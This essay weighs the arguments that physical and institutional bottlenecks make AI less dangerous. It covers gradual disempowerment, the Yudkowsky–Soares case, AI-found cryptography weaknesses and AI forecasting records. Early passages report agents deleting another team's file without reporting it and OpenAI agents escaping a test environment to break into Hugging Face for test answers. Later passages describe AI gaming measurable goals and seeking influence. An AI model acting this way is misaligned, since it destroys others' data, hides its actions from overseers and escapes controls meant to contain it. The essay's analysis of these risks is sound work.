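*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classified 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, but only 6% as reward hacking. It rated 121 as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about disasters than routine successes, so the reports can't show how common such incidents are. They do suggest that many agents cause damage by doing a job carelessly or too zealously, without any aim of their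 own.

Faisal describes a small example from Gray Swan's tests. An agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent caused this loss even though its goal lasted no longer than the task. Rare accidents of this kind add up when companies run agents in large numbers. If one task in 100,000 causes irreversible damage, agents that complete ten million tasks a day will cause 100 such accidents daily.

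A short-lived aim can also be enough for a serious attack. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The agents kept going despite obstacles, as a goal-directed system would, but nothing in this account suggests they had any aim beyond a good score.

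## Do limits on speed make AI less dangerous?

Most bottleneck arguments are about how slowly AI can change the physical world. They offer little reassurance about attacks like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't require a laboratory, a robot or a hired worker. Skeptics have often treated these arguments as reasons not to worry. Kelly, for example, concluded from the slowness of experiments that his readers could ignore the singularity for the rest of their lives.

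Getting from "AI cannot transform the world quickly" to "AI is not a grave danger" takes three more premises, which often go unstated:

1. AI can do grave harm only by acting in the physical world.
2. Grave harm has to happen quickly, because slow harm leaves people time to stop it.
3. People will use that time well.

If any of them is false, AI could change the world slowly and still be very dangerous.

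### What people gain from slow change

The best recent case for relying on slowness is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Developers first have to turn a new method into a product, then early users have to adopt it, and then organizations have to change how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of programming, where language models led to AI code editors, which individuals then began using to make simple apps. In fields where mistakes can kill people, adoption lags invention by decades.

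Slow adoption limits how many people a fault can hurt before someone fixes it. Suppose engineers need six months to fix a fault after it appears. If use of the product doubles every year, about 1.4 times as many people will depend on it by the time it is fixed. If use grows a thousandfold in a year, about 32 times as many will. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had time to change its software before expanding further, because most American cities had no driverless cars yet.

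This argument is about how AI spreads, so a better model doesn't refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said that readers who started agreeing with them because they were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood their view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is not much evidence against that view.

Their position has since become less reassuring. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. But they also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They plan to run regular tests for early warning of this. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm"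 between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers.

If AI does speed up its own development, slow adoption could become a disadvantage. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, train its staff and replace old equipment before it can use a new system. An attacker faces none of these delays and might go through several generations of AI tools while the hospital is approving one.

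Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't conclude that slow change is safe, and they say institutions need serious reform. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse and accidents. They call this resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks, which implies that people have not used the available time especially well.

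### Losing control without a takeover

In "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe with no obvious turning point. Machine learning is better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals that are hard to measure, such as less crime. At first, reported crime and actual crime fall together. As AI gets better at reducing reported crime, it may find ways that don't make anyone safer, such as discouraging victims from going to the police. People can correct the measure when they notice the problem, but it gets harder to notice as the AI's methods become more sophisticated.

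People could meanwhile hand over their decisions through a series of sensible choices. A bank might do it like this:

1. The bank has AI recommend which loans to make, and employees check every recommendation.
2. The AI is right more often than the employees, so they start checking only a sample.
3. Rivals that check even less can lend faster and more cheaply, so the bank cuts back further.
4. Employees lose the skill of assessing loans, and the bank stops hiring people who have it.
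5. The AI's reasons become too complicated for anyone left at the bank to judge.

By then the bank can't take the decisions back without losing most of its business. The process could take 20 years, but the extra time doesn't remove the pressure to continue. If a cautious bank grows by 3% a year and a rival of the same size grows by 5%, the cautious bank will be about a third smaller after 20 years. Programmers already face some of this pressure. For example, people at Anthropic could not review Claude's code as fast as it wrote it.

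Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to whole societies in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated its army and police would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Something similar happens in some countries where oil funds the government. Losses in one area also make losses elsewhere harder to reverse. People who earn less have less political influence, so they are less likely to get laws passed that would restore their incomes. If this is right, AI's need for human labor protects people only until their employers automate the work, which could happen without any AI plotting against them.

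Retired people are a partial counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions. Other people could also keep their votes, own shares in AI companies, and pass laws that require human approval for important decisions. But retired people's votes count because officials, judges and police officers carry out the results, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of that work too. People could also ask AI to warn them if they were losing control, but they would need to know whether its warnings were honest, and Christiano thought that kind of quality would be hard to measure.

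Christiano also thought that a slow handover could end abruptly. Some AI systems might learn to seek influence because it helped them perform well in training. If such systems ran much of the economy and people could no longer manage without them, a war or natural disaster could make many of them fail at once.

Nobody has yet documented a major institution losing control of its decisions in this way. The theory is hard to test early, because the first stages of such a loss look the same as successful automation. Still, it doesn't require AI to act quickly, so bottlenecks don't count against it. The second premise would hold only if people could recognize the process and agree to stop it before stopping became too disruptive.

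### Why extra time might not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubt that people could make good use of extra time while AI kept improving. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a model trained to behave as its developers want may still have goals quite different from those intended. Developers can test and correct a system while it is too weak to resist them. But if the first system strong enough to defeat humanity has the wrong goals, nobody will get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't reach after launch.

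Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI because they think ten more years of testing weak systems would help only if the lessons carried over to a strong one. Slow adoption by factories and hospitals would not have the same effect as stopping development, since AI could keep getting more capable while the rest of the economy caught up.

Their argument depends on a fairly sharp line between systems that can defeat humanity and systems that can't, and bottlenecks would blur that line. An AI that needed years to build its own factories could make mistakes in that time. A less careful AI might act too early and fail, which would give people a warning and a second attempt. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of sorts. But reckless systems are more likely than patient ones to give such warnings, so developers might train away the recklessness and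 wrongly conclude they had solved the problem.

The value of the extra time therefore depends on how people use it. They could find ways to identify a model's goals, or agree on limits that competition between companies can't undermine. If they used the time only to make AI more capable and useful, they might face the same problem a few years later.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, is a good test of whether AI needs physical skill to do harm. It protects bank passwords, calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps keep hackers out of cars and electrical grids, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Someone who could break it might steal money, impersonate officials or cause blackouts from a desk.

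In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Neither the companies nor the government has said which systems are vulnerable.

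These findings count against the first premise. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the weaknesses to cause harm, but bottlenecks in laboratories, factories or robotics would not have delayed an attacker who found them. This time the companies found the weaknesses first because they test their models' capabilities before release, which gives defenders some time to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research.

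The replacement for vulnerable cryptography already exists, but installing it is slow. *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (Bellovin, 2026) traces the effort back to 2015, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told its partners to prepare for the change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then had to develop standards. President Trump set deadlines for federal agencies in a June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, as *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports.

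| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The NSA tells its partners to prepare |
| 2024 | NIST releases the first standards |
| 2030 | Deadline for new encryption in the most important federal systems |
| 2031 | Deadline for new digital signatures in the same systems |
| 2035 | Deadline for agencies to finish the whole change |

The plan allowed 20 years between the first warning and the last deadline. Its deadlines were set with quantum computers in mind, before the government announced what AI had found.

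Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, started preparing for post-quantum cryptography early, in 2019, and still doesn't aim to finish until 2029 (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) reports that over two-thirds of the browser traffic reaching the company's network had post-quantum encryption by June 2026. The switch to post-quantum digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine, was much further behind. The new signatures are larger, which can slow some connections, and browsers, servers and the organizations that issue certificates all have to upgrade together.

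Systems can also stay vulnerable after adding the new method if they still support the old one. After researchers found a serious flaw in an old security protocol in 2014, many servers kept supporting it so that older software would still work. Attackers could force a connection to fall back to the old protocol and exploit the flaw, and it took years for everyone to turn it off.

A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why this delay matters. Suppose data has to stay secret for *x* years, replacing the old cryptography takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break it in *z* years. Some of the data will be exposed if

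*x* + *y* > *z*.

Medical records may have to stay secret for 20 years. If replacing their encryption takes five years and an attack on the old encryption is ten years away, a record sent just before the replacement will be readable for the last 15 of those 20 years. The attacker only has to copy the encrypted record when it is sent and wait. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

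In this formula, delaying the attack by a year shortens the exposure by a year, and delaying the replacement by a year lengthens it by the same amount. Slow institutions therefore make people safer only if they delay attackers more than defenders. That might be true of a weapon that takes a factory to build, but it is less likely for an attack that needs only computers when the defense involves every bank, hospital and government office.

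The danger is smaller for data that soon loses its value. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but that most people won't care if someone can read their shopping history by then. Signatures can be replaced as late as the day before the attack works, because an attacker can't forge one until then.

Organizations can also move faster once they have a reason to. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the change in their systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027. NIST (2026) called on all organizations to speed up and said it was urgent to re-examine earlier projections. But Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed upgrade would cost far more than a planned one and could take down important systems in the process.

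The June order binds only federal agencies. It requires some of them to help operators of critical infrastructure with the change, but Cloudflare points out that it sets no firm deadline for those operators. These operators run the country's energy, water, transportation and health care systems, where a cyberattack could most easily injure people.

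## Why these objections aged better than claims that AI was impossible or far off

In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but that working on it now would not be productive.

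Ng claimed both that the danger was very distant and that nobody could usefully prepare for it yet. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Quantum computers that can break today's encryption don't exist yet, but cryptographers have already written standards for encryption designed to withstand them. Ng still had a point, because many of today's safety experiments need models that nobody had built in 2015.

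Ng's evidence that human-level AI was distant came from translation. Baidu's systems had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated worse than people. Ng concluded that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Today's models still need much more text than a person does, so he was probably right that people learn differently. But with some new ideas and much more computing power, the models became good translators.

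According to a reader's summary in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that human-level AI was not near, that it would raise important issues once it was, and that people should discuss those issues but not act on them yet. This milder position has aged better than Ng's comparison, partly because "not near" is a much weaker claim than "hundreds of years".

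### What experts expected

Ng was more skeptical than most of the AI researchers who answered surveys. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Toby Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts, while 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were the most willing to answer. But the 29 experts gave a median date of 2050, only ten years later.

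Later surveys used different definitions, so not all of their dates are comparable.

| When asked | What the AI must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task that people can do | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
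| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Spring 2026 | 90% of non-physical work, better than the top 10% of experts | 2050 |

The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the forecast date moved by one year between the first two surveys and by thirteen between the last two, a period in which ChatGPT came out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) describes the 2019 survey, which included some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but so few people answered both surveys that the change could be due to chance.

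The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts as much as several years of AI progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when the chance of AI automating every task would reach 50%, and asked others how likely it was by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. These surveys are good evidence that Ng's "hundreds of years" was an unusual view, but they aren't precise enough to date human-level AI to within a few decades.

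Experts have done better with specific, short-term forecasts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored researchers' forecasts for a set of milestones and found six too early and six too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasts for 2025 were also fairly accurate, except on a cybersecurity test where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

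Forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months later. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025) came closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of these experts put the chance of a solution at around 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

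One of the best forecasts came from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy. In 2020 he predicted that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians laughed because he had only two data points, and says that his date now looks conservative.

Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Believers in bottlenecks would predict fast progress with small economic effects. But most people would expect the same so soon after a technology improves, and the leading AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected.

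### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, two forecasting groups moved their dates for superhuman AI much closer. The AI Futures Project is known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), says that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The other group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026).

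These dates are more than twenty years earlier than the 2050 in the last row of the table, which comes from the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues described. Jason Lee reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) that the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematics and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The timing may explain part of the gap, but experts who saw the same evidence would probably still disagree by many years.

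The AI Futures Project has a fairly good record. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. By contrast, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that in October 2022 superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, gave only about a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed.

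The November forecast relies most heavily on METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, and this is its main weakness. Three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even using their most aggressive model. They concluded that their model had been too slow, but such a large surprise is also a reason to check the measurement, and outsiders can't see most of METR's evidence. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the case for 2027 loses much of its support.

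Strictly speaking, nobody has refuted Ng, because no superintelligence exists yet. But anyone who accepts his comparison now has to be confident that almost every group of forecasters is wrong by centuries. AI researchers also seem less inclined to wait. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those in a new survey favor slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

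### Claims that machines could never do it

Claims that AI could never reach some level of ability used to be common even among experts. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 50 of the 123 people who answered one question said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and a quarter of the 80 who replied said superintelligence would never arrive.

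The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known claims that AI's skill had a ceiling. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to one called Mac Hack. Dreyfus fairly protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting the future. But in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he did set limits on digital computers, dividing intelligent activities into four kinds. He wrote that computers could manage simple associations and simple formal games such as tic-tac-toe, but could handle chess and Go only in part and could not solve riddles or translate everyday language.

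Computers have since passed all of these limits. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, and language models translate and solve riddles. Dreyfus's reason for the limits has held up much better. He argued that human skill depends on bodily experience and a feel for context that nobody can write down as rules, and programs made of hand-written rules did fail at ordinary language. Neural networks succeeded by learning from examples instead.

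Roger Penrose's ceiling claim, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), is based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The argument has three steps:

1. For any consistent set of rules that a computer could use to prove facts about arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove.
2. A mathematician who understands the rules can see that this statement is true.
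3. So mathematicians must be doing something that no set of rules can capture.

Most logicians and philosophers reject the argument because of the second step. To see that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent. People can check this for a short list of rules, but nobody could check it for rules complicated enough to describe a human brain. People also make mistakes and contradict themselves, so whatever rules they follow may not be consistent.

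The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't contradict Gödel. Lean works by fixed rules, so it can't prove some true statements, but the Riemann hypothesis was not one of them. Penrose made the stronger claim that no computer could properly imitate even the outward effects of human understanding. His example in *Shadows of the Mind* was a chess program that captured a rook and so opened the wall of pawns that had kept the program safe. Programs now prove theorems that no human had managed to prove, which is strong evidence against his claim.

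Advances in AI aren't evidence against Penrose's view that computation cannot produce consciousness, because there is no agreed test for whether a model has experiences. This claimed limit on AI has survived in full, but like Searle's argument about understanding, it makes no difference to the case for AI risk.

### Five explanations

There are at least five possible reasons why the bottleneck arguments and the doubts about agency have aged better than these claims:

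1. They are true.
2. They concern what happens once AI is very capable, so progress so far has hardly tested them.
3. They are claims of degree, which no single demonstration can refute.
4. Their defenders revised them as AI improved.
5. People remember the objections that lasted and forget similar ones that failed.

More than one of these can apply to the same objection. To tell the first from the second, one has to ask how severe the tests were. Riding a bicycle across a bridge is a poor test of whether it can carry a truck, because a weak bridge would pass too. Bayes' rule puts this into numbers:

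odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose someone in 2010 thought a ceiling claim was as likely to be true as false, and that the progress since then had a 2% chance of happening if the claim was true and a 50% chance if it was false. The even odds then fall to 0.02/0.50, or 1 to 25, which is a probability of about 4%. Now suppose the same progress had a 50% chance of happening whether a bottleneck argument was true or false. The ratio is 1, so the argument has survived fifteen years of progress without becoming any more likely to be true.

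How far a claim's probability falls depends on how much the claim ruled out. If the same progress had a 20% chance under a vaguer ceiling claim, that claim's probability would fall only to about 29%. Some evidence does bear on bottlenecks. In the 2026 trial, novices with AI did no better at core laboratory tasks. If someone who believed in the bottleneck had given that result an 80% chance, and someone who doubted it had given 40%, the result would double the odds in favor of the bottleneck.

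An untested objection can also become more prominent without becoming more likely. Suppose a skeptic in 2010 saw an 80% chance that dangerous AI was impossible or remote, and an independent 30% chance that a bottleneck would make it harmless. The chance that at least one objection was right was then 86%. If the 80% falls to 5% and the 30% stays the same, that chance falls to about 34%, nearly all of it from the bottleneck. The skeptic would now talk mostly about bottlenecks, despite having no more reason to believe in them than before.

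### Claims of degree and changes of wording

One proof is enough to refute the claim that no machine can prove a deep theorem. But the claim that experiments will slow AI down is compatible with AlphaFold, the five-week catalyst search, and any other success that still involved some delay. Such a claim needs a number and a date to be testable. For example, "AI will not make biology ten times as fast by 2035" could turn out to be false, and Amodei has in effect predicted something close to the opposite.

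Many skeptics have moved from "cannot" to "not yet" or "not quickly". When Dreyfus reissued his book in 1992, he called it *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Brooks wrote in 2014 that dexterous hands would most likely take centuries, but by 2018 he hoped for them by 2040. In other cases, the weaker claim came later from someone else. Thorstad's objection to an intelligence explosion is more cautious than Chollet's, and Amodei expects experiments to slow AI down far less than Kelly did.

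People should revise their claims when the evidence changes, but it matters whether the new version is easier or harder to test. Brooks's revision made his view easier to test, because people can check his dates within their lifetimes. A skeptic who drops "never" and says only that progress will be slower than enthusiasts expect has made a claim that would be true in almost any future.

### Objections that people forgot

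Some objections would last by luck even if none had merit. If 40 objections each had a 50% chance of failing in each decade, about five would survive three decades, and people would write about those five.

Several early bottleneck arguments failed, including the one about chip design that Vinge described, Allen and Greaves's claim about human-level software, and Naam's example of protein folding. Skeptics seldom repeat these versions now, but they have kept the general principle that some problems get harder faster than machines get better.

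People tend to remember the mistakes of those who claimed AI was impossible or far off more than what they got right. They remember Dreyfus more for losing at chess to a computer than for being right about hand-written rules. A fair comparison would need a list of objections compiled before the results were known. No such list seems to exist, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from selective memory.

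### The objections compared

The table applies the five explanations to each objection. The severity ratings are judgments and, unless otherwise noted, concern the objection as it applies to a superintelligence.

| Objection | What skeptics said | What has tested it | How severely | What would refute it | Why it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Thinking can't replace experiments, so discovery will stay slow (Kelly) | Drug trials, self-driving laboratories, the novice trial | Moderately for today's AI, hardly at all for a superintelligence | Ten years of biology in one, including results in patients | Partly true, and a claim of degree |
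| Returns to intelligence | Extra intelligence achieves less and less (Allen and Greaves, Walsh) | The mathematics of 2026 | Severely for a limit near human ability in mathematics, which failed; weakly elsewhere | Similar advances where no computer can check the answers | A claim of degree, and defenders dropped the failed examples |
| Returns in AI research | Self-improvement will slow down (Chollet, Thorstad) | Anthropic's faster progress | Weakly, because a temporary speed-up fits both views | A pace that keeps rising by more than growth in computing explains | Hardly tested |
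| Physical skill | A dangerous AI would need dexterous hands, which are centuries away (Brooks) | Home robots, driverless cars | Moderately for the timetable, weakly for the need for hands | Reliable robots in unfamiliar homes, or grave harm without any robots | True of today's robots, with revised dates |
| Dependence on people | Machines will probably always need people for energy, materials and repair (Lee) | AI-run shops, chip shortages | Weakly, because nobody has tried to do without people | Robots that maintain power grids, chip factories and one another | True so far, and hardly tested |
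| Lasting goals | Intelligence does not bring ambition or a fixed goal (Pinker, Goertzel) | Tests of preferences, reward-seeking and shutdown | Moderately for current models, weakly for one that could hide its goals | One unintended aim that persists across settings and despite clear instructions | Partly true of current models |
| Tool AI | Advanced AI will by default advise rather than act (Karnofsky) | What companies chose to build | Severely, and it failed as a forecast | The spread of agents already has | Revised into a safety measure |

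The objections about physical skill and dependence on people have held true so far, but this is weaker support for them than it sounds. Robots were already clumsy and data centers already needed staff in 2010, so skeptics get little credit for pointing out limits that everyone could see. They predicted that these limits would outlast great advances in reasoning, but those advances are only a year or two old, so the prediction has had little time to be tested.

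The objection about AI research will probably face a severe test first. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, whereas Chollet and Thorstad would expect any resulting acceleration in AI progress to fade. The objection about experiments will take longer to test, because it takes a long time to get results in patients.
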